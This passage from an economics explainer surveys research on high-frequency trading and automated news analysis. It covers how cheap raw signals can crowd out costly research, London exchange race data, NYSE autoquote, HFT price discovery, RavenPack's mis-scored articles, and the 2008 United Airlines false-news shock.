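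For this reason the threshold in the full model is lower than 0.5. Cheaper raw signals can increase the demand for processed ones only if θ is below 1 − 1/√2, or about 0.29, which means the raw signal is correct less than 65% of the time. The raw signal must also already be fairly cheap, and the processed one must be expensive enough to have few buyers. At θ = 0.2, under Dugast and Foucault's formulas, the processing cost must be within about 2% of the most that buyers could pay when the raw signal is free. In most of the model, therefore, cheaper raw signals reduce the demand for processed ones.

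### How demand for analysis can collapse

As raw signals get cheaper, more traders buy them and the first price reflects them more often. Suppose there are 1,000 ordinary investors, whose combined orders can range from a net sale of 1,000 shares to a net purchase of 1,000, and 500 traders with the raw signal. If the signal is bad, these 500 sell one share each, and total purchases can exceed total sales by at most 500. If the excess is larger, the dealer can infer that the signal is good. With 500 raw-signal traders, the dealer can infer the signal from the orders half the time, and with 1,000, the dealer always can.

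Suppose θ is again 0.6 and the processed signal costs $70 to produce. If nobody trades on the raw signal, buyers of the processed signal can together earn up to $105 (700 buyers making 15 cents each), which covers the cost. If the first price always reflects the raw signal, they can earn at most $60 (500 buyers making 12 cents each). More buyers would not raise this total, because their orders would reveal more of the signal and reduce the other buyers' profits by more than the new buyers earned. No fee can then cover the $70, so nobody produces the signal.

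The formulas give the following results for different costs of the raw signal. "Early" and "late" refer to the prices after the first and second rounds.

| Cost of producing the raw signal | Traders buying the raw signal | Traders buying the processed signal | Squared error, early price | Squared error, late price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80 | 0 | 1,430 | 0.25 | 0.12 |
| $60 | 720 | 600 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
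| $55 | 760 | 0 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Free | 1,000 | 0 | 0.16 | 0.16 |

Demand for the processed signal collapses when the cost of the raw signal falls below about $58. At that point, roughly 550 traders are buying the processed signal, which is the number that maximizes their total profit. Once this maximum profit drops below $70, demand falls to zero in one step. Nobody then learns anything between the two rounds, so the late price is no better than the early one. Further cuts in the raw signal's cost improve both prices a little, but the late price never gets back to 0.12.

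Cheap data can make the early price more accurate but the late price less accurate. In Dugast and Foucault's example, with θ = 0.75, the late price's error is 0.08 when the raw signal is too expensive for anyone to buy and 0.11 when it is free. Someone who used the late price, such as a manager deciding whether to build a factory, would be worse off. A researcher who looked only at the early price would see its error fall from 0.25 to 0.16 and conclude that cheap data had improved the market.

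A collapse occurs only when the processing cost is in a middle range, $60 to $105 in this example. If processing costs less than that, traders still buy the analysis, but fewer of them do. Dugast and Foucault also found that if traders can wait to see the first price before paying for the processed signal, cheap raw signals harm the late price in more cases.

How well the model describes research is less certain. Its processed signal is only a cleaned-up version of the raw one, so traders using either signal compete for the same profit. But an analyst who phones wholesalers may learn something that no headline contained, and a fast trader who buys on the headline does not use up the profit from that information. Displacement is therefore likely to be strongest for analysts who interpret public news more carefully than a program does, and weaker for those who find new facts. Weller's data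 on later company earnings offer one test of how much this difference matters in practice.

Dugast and Foucault also do not claim that displacement makes society poorer. In their model, as in Hirshleifer's exchange economy, trading only moves money between people, so ending an expensive kind of research saves money. The loss appears when people outside the market use the late price to make decisions, and the model does not include those decisions.

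### Traders who have to sell soon

If traders cannot wait, quick signals can displace slow ones even when all signals cost the same and take equally long to obtain. In *Herd on the Street*, Froot, Scharfstein and Stein (1992) pointed out that looking for information nobody else has, as traders are usually thought to do, makes sense only for someone who can hold a share until its price corrects.

Suppose a trader who must sell by this evening has time to study only one of two facts about a $20 share. The first would add $2 to the share's value, but nobody else will notice it until next year. The second would add only 50 cents, but many other traders are studying it and will buy this afternoon. By evening, the price will probably still be $20 if the trader buys on the first fact, but may be $20.50 if the trader buys on the second. The less important fact is more profitable to study because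 other people are about to trade on it.

The argument holds whichever piece of information other traders are studying. There can be several equilibria, each with traders concentrating on a different piece, and Froot and colleagues show that the popular piece may be "completely unrelated to fundamentals". A pattern in past prices that is unrelated to an asset's value could be profitable for a while if enough traders followed it. This outcome is worse than the one in Dugast and Foucault's model, because the 1992 model has no later traders to trade against the noise, whereas in Dugast and Foucault's the quick traders' signal is at least partly true and slower traders can correct its errors.

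That difference also shows that the argument depends on short horizons. A fund with patient investors could buy on the $2 fact and wait a year, and if enough such funds exist, they can profit well from the herd's mistakes. Short horizons do the most damage where patient money is scarce or where holding a position against the crowd is expensive. High-frequency traders have short horizons almost by definition, but so does a fund manager whose clients withdraw their money after one bad quarter.

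### Paying for speed and paying for information

In Dugast and Foucault's model, an early signal is always a rough one. *Speed Acquisition* (Huang and Yueshen, 2018) separates speed from precision. Each investor can pay for a more precise signal about an asset's value, and can also pay to trade in the first of two rounds instead of the second. There is only one kind of information, so rough signals cannot crowd out better ones, but the late price can still become less informative about the asset's value.

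A price's informativeness can be measured by its precision, which is one divided by the variance of the remaining uncertainty. If investors all have equally good signals, the precision a group adds is proportional to the square of its size. Doubling the number of informed investors doubles their combined order but leaves everyone else's random orders unchanged, so the variance of the informed orders quadruples relative to that of the random orders.

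With 100 investors all trading in the slow round, the contribution is proportional to 100², or 10,000. If 10 pay to be fast, it is 10² + 90², or 8,200. It falls to 5,000 with 50 in each round and returns to 8,200 with 90 in the fast round. The late price therefore gets worse when speed first becomes affordable and improves again once most investors have bought it. Each investor knows as much as before, but they are now split between two rounds, so the random orders hide more of their information. In the earlier example of 100 facts, traders still discover 60, but the price reflects fewer of them.

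In the paper's numerical illustration, the precision of the late price falls by up to 40% if each investor's signal is fixed. It falls by only about 12% if investors can choose how much information to buy, because they buy more when a less accurate price makes information more valuable.

Cheaper information can set off the same process. When information is expensive and nearly everyone is slow, a fall in its cost makes all investors better informed. The slow ones then compete more fiercely with each other, and some pay for speed to escape that competition. Speed and information are complements in this case, meaning that making one cheaper increases demand for the other. When many investors are already fast, the fiercer competition is in the first round, and cheaper information leads some of them to stop paying for speed, so the two are substitutes.

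In Huang and Yueshen's model, the late price gets worse because speed and information are complements. Cheaper information draws investors into the fast round, which splits trading between rounds. The late price worsens when the two are most clearly complements and recovers later. Huang and Yueshen suggest that rules forcing companies to disclose more could have this unintended effect.

The gap between the rounds can represent anything from less than a second to several weeks. Huang and Yueshen think of the fast investors mainly as hedge funds and the slow ones as mutual funds or pension funds, which face more compliance checks before they can trade. The model therefore describes competition between investment firms over days better than it describes races lasting microseconds, when hardly any ordinary investors would trade.

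### Learning from other people's orders

Traders can also profit from research done by others. In the models so far, every trader has some signal about the asset. Yang and Zhu (2020), in *Back-Running*, studied traders they call back-runners, who have no such signal and learn only from the past orders of informed investors.

In Yang and Zhu's model, an investor who has done research wants to buy in two rounds, so as not to push the price up too quickly. After the first round, other traders, called back-runners, get an imperfect view of the investor's order. If it was a large purchase, they guess that the investor has good news and buy alongside in the second round, which raises the price the investor has to pay. Yang and Zhu had high-frequency traders in mind, and they cite studies of the Swedish and Canadian share markets in which such firms end up trading in the same direction as large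 institutions. In the model, though, back-runners have no advantage in speed and trade at the same time as everybody else.

The investor can defend against back-runners by adding random purchases or sales to the first order, which makes it harder to read. Yang and Zhu's formulas imply that about 8% of the variance in that order is deliberate noise if there is one back-runner, and about 45% if there are ten, assuming one investor, equal amounts of ordinary trading in both rounds, and back-runners who see the first order perfectly. The noise costs the investor money in the first round, but it misleads the back-runners, and the investor can trade against their mistakes in the second.

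When there are many back-runners, giving them a clearer view of the order can even lower their profits and raise the investor's, because the investor responds by adding more noise. The investor generally loses when there are few back-runners and they see the order clearly. Back-running will therefore often reduce the reward for research, but not always. The model takes the investor's information as given, so any effect on the amount of research has to be inferred from these profits.

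The effect on prices is also mixed. In a draft, Yang and Zhu (2016) stated that back-running delays price discovery, but the published version qualifies this claim. If there are so few back-runners that the investor adds no noise, an extra one makes the price more accurate in both rounds, because the investor hurries to trade before they catch on. If there are many back-runners, an extra one makes both prices more accurate only when there is more ordinary trading in the second round than in the first, and makes them less accurate when there is less of it in the second round.

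Yang and Zhu estimate that for every $10,000 that small private investors trade in US shares, back-runners earn about $5 to $30 and institutional investors earn $70 to $80. By these figures, the institutional investors, who do the research, keep most of the profit from it. The estimate comes from a model with only two trading rounds a day, so it is probably best read as an order of magnitude.

*The Effects of High-Frequency Anticipatory Trading* (Xu and Cheng, 2023) models a high-frequency trader who detects an investor's large order on its way to the market and is fast enough to trade before it arrives. The effect on the investor depends on how much the trader dislikes holding shares. A trader who does not mind holding them buys ahead of the investor and then again alongside, which always leaves the investor worse off. A trader who wants to end with few shares buys ahead and then sells to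 the investor when the order arrives. This can help the investor, particularly if the trader's forecast of the order is poor or there is plenty of other fast trading to hide the early purchases.

In both cases the price moves towards the asset's value sooner, but its final error does not shrink, because the fast trader brings no new information to the market. The faster adjustment does not reduce accuracy as long as the investor keeps doing research, which Xu and Cheng, like Yang and Zhu, assume.

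### When speed and research help each other

In Dugast and Foucault's model, the easiest way to protect the late price is to make the processed signal cheaper along with the raw one. A lower processing cost never makes the early price less accurate, and it makes the late price more accurate or leaves it unchanged. In the example with θ = 0.6, suppose that the raw signal becomes free while the cost of the processed one drops from $70 to $40. About 790 traders then buy the processed signal. The late error is 0.11, slightly below the 0.12 from before anyone traded on raw data, and the early error falls from 0.25 to 0.16. The late price becomes less accurate when technology cuts the cost of the raw signal much faster than the cost of processing it.

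Quick signals also do no harm where there was no research to displace. If the processed signal in the example cost more than $105, nobody would have bought it, and a cheap raw signal would cut the error from 0.25 to 0.16 with no later loss. This might be true of shares in small companies that no analyst follows.

Speed and research can also go together inside one firm. In Huang and Yueshen's model, fast investors always buy more information than slow ones, because information is worth more to an investor who can use it before other trades move the price. A rule that made everyone equally slow would remove that extra reason to do research. As speed gets cheaper, however, more investors trade in the first round, which reduces the profit for each of them, and each buys less information than the first few did.

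## Exchange records of what fast trading does to prices within seconds

According to the sniping model, when public news changes a share's value, several firms will go for the same stale quote at almost the same moment. For years nobody could count these races, because ordinary exchange data contain only the messages that change the order book. The data therefore omit failed attempts, such as a sniper's order that arrives too late or a market maker's request to cancel an offer that someone has just bought. *The Race to Exploit Stock Price Differences between Exchanges*, a summary from the US National Bureau of Economic Research, compares this to seeing only the winner of a race.

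Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2022), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, found the losers in the London Stock Exchange's message data, which include every request from a trader and every reply from the exchange. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority used its legal powers to obtain the data, which cover the 350 largest UK-listed companies over 43 trading days in 2015 and contain about 2.2 billion messages. The exchange's equipment recorded when each message reached the outer edge of its network, accurate to a microsecond.

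### How to recognise a race

Suppose a market maker's offer of 300 shares at $20.03 has just gone stale, and no one else is selling at that price. The message data might look like this:

| Arrival (microseconds) | Message | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Firm A: buy 300 at $20.03, now or not at all | Filled |
| 8 | Firm B: buy 300 at $20.03, now or not at all | Expired |
| 60 | Market maker: cancel the offer | Too late |

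Ordinary data would contain only a trade of 300 shares. The trade could have come from a pension fund that wanted the shares for its own reasons.

Aquilina and colleagues counted a race when at least two traders acted on the same share, price and side of the book at the same time, at least one of them tried to take the quote, and at least one succeeded while another failed. No two messages arrive at exactly the same instant, so the researchers treated messages as simultaneous if the second arrived too soon to be a reaction to the first. The exchange typically took about 150 microseconds to process a message and report the result, and the fastest firms needed at least 29 more to respond. In the example, anything that arrives within 179 microseconds of firm A's order must be a response to the same news, not to firm A. The researchers calculated this window separately for each race and capped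 it at 500 microseconds.

By this definition, the average share in the FTSE 100, the index of the largest companies, had 537 races a day, or about one a minute. Shares in the next 250 companies averaged 70, and some had hardly any. The winner beat the first loser by 79 microseconds on average, and most often by 5 to 10. In about 4% of races, the loser's message arrived first, but small random delays inside the exchange reversed the order.

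The races in a typical FTSE 100 share lasted a total of 0.043 seconds a day and accounted for about 22% of its trading volume. Coincidence cannot explain these races, because if messages arrived at random, two that could belong to a race would arrive this close together only one to four times a day.

### Who wins and what they win

Six firms won 82% of the races. Cancellations won about one race in ten in London, whereas the market maker cancels in time in one race out of five in the five-firm example of the sniping model. The London rate was lower largely because many of the stale quotes belonged to slower participants. Firms outside the top six supplied 58% of the volume traded in races, but tried to cancel in fewer than 8% of the races in which their quotes were at stake.

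Slow market makers can survive being sniped if the spread is wide enough. At the half-spread of 0.91 cents in the earlier example, a slow market maker would break even, collecting 9.1 cents a minute from investors and losing all of it to snipers. Investors would pay the same spread they pay a fast market maker.

The average race in a FTSE 100 share was worth about £2, or half a tick (a tick is the smallest amount by which a price can change). Aquilina and colleagues measured this by comparing the price in the race with the mid price ten seconds later. By this measure, 29% of races lost money, so the signals that triggered them were less reliable than the sniping model assumes. In these races the price usually moved the winner's way, but not far enough to cover the half-spread. Most losing races therefore look like responses to real but minor news rather than false news.

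### How the cost to investors is calculated

If sniping stopped, market makers would no longer have to recover their losses from it, but they would still lose money to traders with private information. The calculation has to separate the two. Take the earlier example, with ten investors a minute and one public jump of 10 cents, and add one jump a minute that only a single informed trader knows about. The market maker loses on both jumps, so the half-spread h satisfies

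10 × h = 2 × (10 − h), which gives h = 1.67 cents.

Without sniping, only the private jump would remain. The equation would be 10 × h = 10 − h, and the half-spread would fall by 45% to 0.91 cents.

The same 45% can be calculated without knowing how many jumps are private. Snipers earn 10 − 1.67 = 8.3 cents a minute. Outside races, the ten investors and the informed trader pay 11 × 1.67 = 18.3 cents in half-spreads. Dividing 8.3 by 18.3 gives 45%. An exchange's messages contain enough information to measure both amounts.

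In London, race profits came to about £132,000 a day, or 0.42 basis points of all trading (a basis point is a hundredth of a percent) and 0.53 basis points of trading outside races. Dividing the 0.53 by the average half-spread, which was just over 3 basis points, gives a saving of 17%. Someone who trades £10,000 of shares outside a race pays about 53 pence because of sniping.

The 17% estimate depends on the assumptions that competition would pass the whole saving on to investors, that everyone else would trade as before, that the price ten seconds later is a fair measure of value, and that spreads are free to narrow. Where the tick is too large for spreads to narrow, market makers might instead offer more shares at the same price.

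A comparison that relies on less theory supports the main idea. Once price moves over the next ten seconds are counted, traders who supplied liquidity lost 1.8 basis points on their trades in races and earned 0.2 basis points on the rest. When someone took their quotes in a race, the fastest firms lost nearly as much as slower ones did.

The largest uncertainty is how close together two messages must be to count as simultaneous:

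| Window | Share of volume in races | Race profits (basis points of all volume) | Saving without sniping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 microseconds | 10% | 0.20 | 7% |
| 200 microseconds | 19% | 0.35 | 14% |
| Main definition | 21% | 0.42 | 17% |
| 500 microseconds | 35% | 0.60 | 28% |
| 3 milliseconds | 44% | 0.74 | 42% |

A short window misses races against slightly slower firms, but lengthening it may bring in traders who were reacting to each other. Even the longest window misses races in which the losers saw they were too late and sent nothing. The 17% is best read as the middle of a wide range.

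Race profits rose and fell with trading volume and, a little less closely, with volatility. Aquilina and colleagues used the link with volume to estimate profits of about £60 million a year in UK shares and $5 billion worldwide (range $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion). The worldwide figure assumes that sniping profits are the same fraction of trading volume everywhere as they were in London in 2015. American shares trade on many exchanges at once, which creates more chances for a quote to go stale, so the true figure could be quite different.

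The researchers consider the cost too small for ordinary households saving for retirement to worry about, but it is substantial for a fund that trades billions of pounds of shares or a firm deciding whether to buy a faster connection.

### Narrower spreads after the New York exchange automated its quotes

Fast programs can also reduce trading costs, and the best early evidence comes from a change at the New York Stock Exchange in 2003. Until then, the specialists who ran trading in each share had to publish the best bid and ask by hand, and their clerks typed all day and could barely keep up. Between January and May 2003, the exchange introduced autoquote, software that published a new quote whenever the order book changed. It started with six large companies and added others in stages, so Hendershott, Jones and Menkveld (2008), in *Does Algorithmic Trading Improve Liquidity?*, could compare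 shares that already had autoquote with shares that did not yet have it.

Programs now received current prices at once and sent more orders and cancellations in response. Electronic messages rose by about 50% in the most active shares. In the largest fifth of companies, quoted half-spreads narrowed by 0.5 basis points, compared with an average of 5.3 from 2001 to 2005. According to Hendershott and colleagues, an increase in algorithmic trading that narrowed spreads by 10% also reduced the amount on offer at the best prices by about 4%. They found no reliable effect in smaller companies, possibly because most of those received autoquote on the same final day, which left little to compare.

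Hendershott and colleagues found that spreads narrowed because prices moved less against liquidity suppliers in the five minutes after a trade. This was probably because programs were better than people at replacing stale quotes before anyone could trade against them. They had expected competition between programs to narrow spreads by reducing suppliers' profits, but suppliers earned more per trade.

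The published version's abstract, reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Does algorithmic trading improve liquidity?* (2011), adds that algorithmic trading "enhances the informativeness of quotes". For example, after good news, a market maker might raise its offer from $20.03 to $20.13 before anyone bought at the old price, so the quote would reflect the news without a trade. This improves short-run price efficiency, not price informativeness.

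The study measures algorithmic trading by the number of electronic messages relative to trading volume. This measure also captures programs that split a pension fund's large order into small pieces, so the study does not isolate high-frequency trading. The study's findings are compatible with the London results, because replacing a clerk with a computer is a much larger change than making a fast computer a few microseconds faster. Aquilina and colleagues note that most of the fall in trading costs seems to have come between the mid-1990s and the mid-2000s.

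Later evidence on speed itself is also favourable. Hasbrouck and Saar (2013) linked more low-latency activity on Nasdaq to more shares displayed in the order book and lower short-term volatility. They concluded that such activity need not harm long-term investors.

### Separating lasting price changes from temporary errors

A price can move because a share's value has changed or because a large order has temporarily pushed the price away from that value. Brogaard, Hendershott and Riordan (2014), in *High-Frequency Trading and Price Discovery*, examined whether HFT firms trade in the direction of the first kind of movement or the second. They used Nasdaq records for 120 shares in 2008 and 2009, in which the exchange had marked the trades of 26 HFT firms.

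Nobody can observe the two kinds of movement separately, but they leave different traces. A change in value stays in the price, whereas a temporary error fades. Suppose a share jumps from $20.00 to $20.04, then trades at $20.03 a second later, at $20.025 a second after that, and settles near $20.02. Two cents of the jump were lasting and two were an error that halved every second. Brogaard and colleagues described this with three equations:

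price = lasting value + temporary error

change in lasting value = κ × unexpected HFT buying + other news

temporary error = φ × previous error + ψ × HFT buying + other noise

Here "buying" means purchases minus sales, and φ is the fraction of an error that remains one step later. The estimates of κ, φ and ψ for each share and each day are the values that make the observed prices most likely. Separating the two parts requires assuming that the "other news" and "other noise" are unrelated.

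A positive κ means HFT firms buy when the lasting value is rising. A negative ψ means they tend to sell when the price is temporarily too high and buy when it is too low. In the example, a firm that bought at $20.00 and sold at $20.04 would have done both.

Brogaard and colleagues found a positive κ and a negative ψ, both on average and on the most volatile days. In their 2013 working paper, $10,000 of unexpected HFT buying in a large company was associated with a lasting price rise of 0.21 basis points, or about four hundredths of a cent on a $20 share. Roughly half of a temporary error remained after each step. A negative ψ could mean either that prices had moved too far and were being corrected or that they were slow to absorb news. The HFT firms tended to trade against the price movements of the previous few seconds, which fits the first explanation better.

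These results came from orders that demanded liquidity. When HFT firms supplied it, they tended to buy just before the lasting value fell and sell just before it rose. But the Nasdaq records contain only completed trades, so they omit the quotes a firm updated in time and include ones it failed to update. A study that counts quotes as well as trades can therefore reach a different conclusion. The abstract of a talk at Imperial College London reports that HFT firms account for 60% to 80% of price discovery, mainly through their limit orders.

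The HFT firms' liquidity-demanding orders predicted price changes for only three or four seconds, while those of other traders did so for eight or nine. Brogaard and colleagues caution that if the information behind the HFT firms' trades would have become public anyway, correcting prices a few seconds earlier may be worth little, or less than it costs slower investors. They also point out that nobody knows how other traders would have behaved without HFT firms, so the equations show who traded in the right direction but not how accurate prices would have been without those firms.

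### The seconds after economic news

Economic announcements allow a more direct test because researchers know when the news came out and whether it was good or bad. The 2013 working paper examines 209 releases of US statistics, such as consumer confidence and factory orders, and counts a release as good news if the number beat the average analyst forecast.

Prices started to move at once but kept drifting in the same direction for several seconds. HFT firms bought on good news and sold on bad news with their liquidity-demanding orders. They did the opposite with their quotes, on a larger scale, so overall they sold on good news and bought on bad news.

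Brogaard and colleagues compared HFT firms' liquidity-demanding orders, from one second before to one second after each announcement, with price changes between two and ten seconds after it. Prices tended to continue in the direction of those orders. If the firms had pushed prices too far, heavy buying should have been followed by a fall. The firms seem to have profited from prices that had not finished adjusting, and to have helped them adjust.

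Much of what HFT firms trade on is even more mechanical than an economic statistic. When the order book has many bids but few offers, the price is more likely to rise in the next second, and the Nasdaq firms bought then. Brogaard and colleagues also cite a 2013 paper by Hirschey, which found that HFT firms' liquidity-demanding orders in one second predict those of other traders in the following seconds. Both kinds of trading can move a price towards its lasting value sooner, but the information comes from the market's own data or from other people's orders.

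Brogaard and colleagues estimate that HFT firms earned only about 43 cents for every $10,000 they traded, before the cost of staff and technology. Getco, a large HFT firm that later published its accounts, had costs equal to about two thirds of its revenue in those years. That fits the prediction that competing firms spend much of what they earn from speed on getting faster, although Getco's accounts cover its whole business, not only its spending on speed.

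The working paper has no equivalent test for news about individual companies, because the time stamps in the database the researchers obtained did not match when the news reached the market. An error of a few seconds makes it impossible to tell who reacted first, though it would hardly matter in a study of quarterly earnings.

### Prices that are wrong for months

By every measure in these studies, the jump from $20 to $22 in the unsold-goods example would have been a success, even though the price then stayed $6 too high for three months. Aquilina and colleagues check the price ten seconds after a race, and by then a sniper who bought at $20 would have been $2 ahead. Hendershott and colleagues look five minutes ahead. Brogaard and colleagues fit their equations to one day at a time, so "permanent" means roughly that a change lasted the rest of the day. Under their method, the whole $2 would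 have counted as a change in value on the day of the headline, and the fastest buyers would have counted as well informed.

These horizons suit studies of short-run price efficiency, where most of the evidence favours fast trading. But they cannot show whether later prices become less accurate, as they do in Dugast and Foucault's model. An analyst who decides that phoning the wholesalers is no longer profitable sends no order, so even London's message data, which include every failed attempt to trade, would contain no sign of that decision.

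## Natural experiments with news that machines or markets misread

Exchange records show how fast a price moves after news, but not what moved it. If a share price jumps half a second after a headline, traders may have reacted to the news itself or to a computer program's rating of it. The rating usually matches the news, so their effects are hard to tell apart. In *First to “Read” the News*, von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2020) looked for articles that a widely used program had rated wrongly, in order to separate the two effects.

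The program belongs to RavenPack, which sells news analytics (computer-generated scores of news articles). It processes every article on the Dow Jones Newswire, identifies the companies it mentions, and scores its relevance to each from 0 to 100. It also rates the news as good or bad for each company. Subscribers receive the scores about 300 milliseconds after the article appears, before anyone could read it.

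In a story about a completed takeover, RavenPack gives the buyer a relevance score of 100 and a bank that advised on the deal a score of about 20. It recommends ignoring scores below 90. Share prices moved in the direction of the rating after articles that scored 90 or more, but hardly moved after the others. This does not show that the scores moved prices, because the software may just be good at picking out important news.

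### Articles with two scores

RavenPack launched the service on April 1, 2009, and released improved versions in 2011 and 2012. It also ran each version on old articles going back to February 2004. The researchers could therefore compare the score that traders saw with the score that better software later gave the same article. Treating the later score as correct, they compared three groups:

| Group | Score that traders saw | Later score | Expected price reaction |
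|---|---|---|---|
| Correctly flagged | Relevant | Relevant | Fast and lasting |
| Missed | Not relevant | Relevant | Slower, but as large in the end |
| Wrongly flagged | Relevant | Not relevant | Fast, then reversing |

Suppose two similar companies announce equally good news, but the software fails to recognise the name of one of them. People who read the articles learn the same about both, so any difference in how the market reacts in the first few seconds should come from the score. After two minutes, when people have had time to read and trade, the two prices should have moved about equally far. In an October 2015 draft of the paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues counted 314,570 article-company pairs that the software flagged correctly after the launch and 7,342 that it missed.

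Wrongly flagged articles are harder to study because many of them were actually relevant. Before the launch, when no trader could see the scores, these articles moved prices about three quarters as much as correctly flagged ones. The researchers therefore compared wrongly flagged articles from after the launch with those from before it, rather than with articles that both versions scored as irrelevant.

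### Prices that followed the score

At first, prices moved about as far after wrongly flagged articles as after correctly flagged ones. The moves that followed wrongly flagged articles began to reverse after about 30 seconds, roughly when a fast reader could have finished the article and traded on it. Most of the movement had disappeared within two minutes.

The errors were tiny on average, far smaller than a crash. In the 2015 draft, the launch strengthened the five-second response to wrongly flagged articles by 0.56 basis points, or about a tenth of a cent on a $20 share. This is an average over thousands of articles, so a few errors may have been much larger.

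The evidence for the initial movement is stronger than the evidence for the reversal. A graph of average prices shows the reversal, but the regression estimate, 0.66 basis points, is not statistically significant. That estimate measures the change from the years before the launch. The coefficients imply that between the sixth second and the end of the second minute, prices still drifted in the direction of the rating by about 0.9 basis points after the launch, compared with 1.5 before it. Some of the apparent overreaction may therefore have been price movement that would have happened anyway, but later. The published abstract describes the distortions as small and quickly corrected, which seems fair.

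The comparison between correctly flagged and missed articles gives clearer results. The researchers measured how much of the price reaction came early:

speed = size of 5-second move / (size of 5-second move + size of move over the rest of two minutes).

A stock that rises one cent in the first five seconds and another four cents by the end of two minutes has a speed of 20%. Speed averaged 13%, and a correct flag raised it by 1.3 percentage points, or about a tenth. The first five seconds also accounted for 5.8% of two-minute trading volume on average, and a correct flag raised that proportion by about half a percentage point.

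In those five seconds, prices moved 0.45 basis points further in the direction of the rating after flagged articles than after missed ones. After missed articles, they did not move reliably in that direction. When the draft combines the years before and after the launch, the immediate response to flagged articles barely changes, from 0.34 to 0.37 basis points, while the response to missed articles falls from 0.22 to about zero. Traders who relied on the scores may have stopped reacting to news without a flag. But the fall is only marginally significant, and news may have moved prices less after 2009 for other reasons.

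Flagged articles also made shares temporarily more expensive to trade. The estimates imply that a flag widened a share's effective spread, the cost that traders actually pay, by about 5% for the first five seconds, assuming the spread would otherwise have stayed the same. Von Beschwitz and colleagues think traders without the scores withdrew their offers to avoid trading with subscribers who had them, much as a market maker protects itself from snipers.

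Von Beschwitz, Keim and Massa (2015) compare RavenPack's advantage with a case from July 2013 in *First to 'read' the news*, a column for a general audience. In that case, New York's attorney general rebuked Thomson Reuters for selling survey data to some traders two seconds early. They consider RavenPack's advantage "fairly earned" because the articles are public, but note that it helps a trader in much the same way. They leave open whether faster price adjustment is worth the loss of liquidity.

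### The years before the launch

These results depend on flagged and missed articles being equally important. If the missed articles were vague or badly written, people would also have reacted to them slowly, whatever score the software gave them.

The old scores allow a good test of this because nobody could have traded on them between February 2004 and March 2009. Any difference between the groups in those years would have to come from the articles themselves. The estimated effect of a flag on speed in that period was −0.01 percentage points, compared with 1.3 after the launch, and there was no significant effect on trading volume, direction or liquidity. Year by year, the difference in speed stayed around zero until the launch and then rose. Leaving out the financial crisis gave similar results.

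This placebo test also had plenty of data, with 17,621 missed articles. The column gives a total of 24,963 and describes it as large enough for reliable tests, but only the 7,342 articles from after the launch are direct evidence of how the scores affected prices.

The researchers did not have the exact software that RavenPack sold until September 2010, so they used its successor, which RavenPack told them was very similar. Any differences would have put some articles in the wrong group, which would probably make the effect of the scores look smaller than it was. The study covers only one provider, and some trading firms analyse news with their own programs, so the total effect of automated reading is probably larger.

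The scores had their greatest effect on press releases. In the 2018 version of the paper, von Beschwitz and colleagues said this was because press releases are timelier and easier for programs to interpret. In the published version, they credit the software's skill at "seeing through" the positive spin in press releases. If the later explanation is right, traders who followed the scores were sometimes both faster and better informed than those who took the company's announcement at face value.

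People also follow labels. *Front-Page News* (Fedyk, 2023) compared articles displayed prominently on Bloomberg terminals, the screens on which many professional investors read news, with equally important articles that were not. In the first ten minutes, prominent articles had 240% higher trading volume and 176% larger price moves. An article's position adds no information about the company beyond what is in the text, yet it affected the speed of trading far more than RavenPack's flags did.

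### A bankruptcy reported six years late

On December 10, 2002, the *Chicago Tribune* published an article about the bankruptcy of United Airlines' parent company. On Sunday, September 7, 2008, the article apparently appeared among the most viewed business stories on the website of the *Sun-Sentinel*, a Florida newspaper. A Google program found the article, which had no date tying it to 2002, and added it to Google News. On Monday morning, somebody searching for recent bankruptcies found it and thought it was new.

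Carvalho, Klagge and Moench (2009), in *The Persistent Effects of a False News Shock*, reconstructed what happened next:

| Time | Event | Share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10:53 | An employee of a financial information company sends a summary to a Bloomberg service | $11.85 |
| 10:57 | The price begins to fall sharply | |
| 11:00 | The price reaches its lowest point | $3.00 |
| 11:03 | A headline appears on Bloomberg News terminals | |
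| 11:07 | Nasdaq halts trading | About $8 |
| 11:16 | Bloomberg reports United's denial | Halted |
| 12:30 | Trading resumes | About $11.25 |
| Close | | $10.92 |

At its lowest, the share was down 76% from Friday's close of $12.30. The article gave United's share price as 97 cents, a strong clue to its age. NPR's Schaper reported that the information company said Google had dated the story September 8, 2008, while a *Tribune* spokesman said the content clearly referred to 2002. If the company was right, a program gave the story a false date and a person trusted that date over the text.

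The prices do not show whether programs or people did most of the selling. Carvalho and colleagues cite a 2010 study by Lei and Li, who found that investors traded aggressively with a type of order that can go to several exchanges at once. That suggests a race to trade on the story, but both programs and people could have taken part.

The price rebounded quickly and had recovered more than half of its fall by 11:07, before Bloomberg reported any denial. Some traders must have noticed the mistake, or at least thought the fall excessive. By the time trading resumed, everyone could read that the story was six years old, but the share still closed 11.2% below Friday's price.

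### A week below the expected price

Some of that remaining loss could have had nothing to do with the article, since airline shares move with oil prices and the wider market. To estimate where United's share would have traded without the false news, Carvalho and colleagues used this model:

United's return = constant + a × market return + b × airline return + c × oil return + error.

All returns are net of the risk-free interest rate. The researchers estimated the coefficients from price changes over 15-minute intervals between March 3 and September 5, 2008, the last trading day before the incident. If a is 1.5, for example, and the market rises by 1% while airlines and oil stay level, the model predicts a rise of about 1.5% in United's share price. Starting from Friday's close, the researchers added up these predictions to get an expected price for each later moment.

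The model explains only about 40% of the variation in United's returns, so the expected price becomes less certain over time. The typical error is 1.3% over one interval and grows with the square root of the number of intervals, reaching about 11.5% after three trading days (78 intervals). The share had to trade roughly 20% below its expected price by then to be more than two standard errors too low.

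United's share price was still that low at the end of the third day. From Tuesday to Friday of that week, it was on average 19% below the expected price. It came within one standard error of the expected price on the sixth trading day and reached it on the seventh. Its average deviation from then until September 24 was 0.3%, which makes it less likely that the model had been wrong.

Shares in four airlines that the article was not about also fell. American, Continental, Delta and US Airways were down between 25.6% and 31.8% at their lowest points, and closed down between 2.5% and 5.3%. At the close, these four and United were together worth over $500 million less than on Friday. Carvalho and colleagues found that the effect on the four also lasted for days. One false report led to mistaken prices for several companies, because selling the other airlines might have been sensible if United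 had really gone bankrupt.

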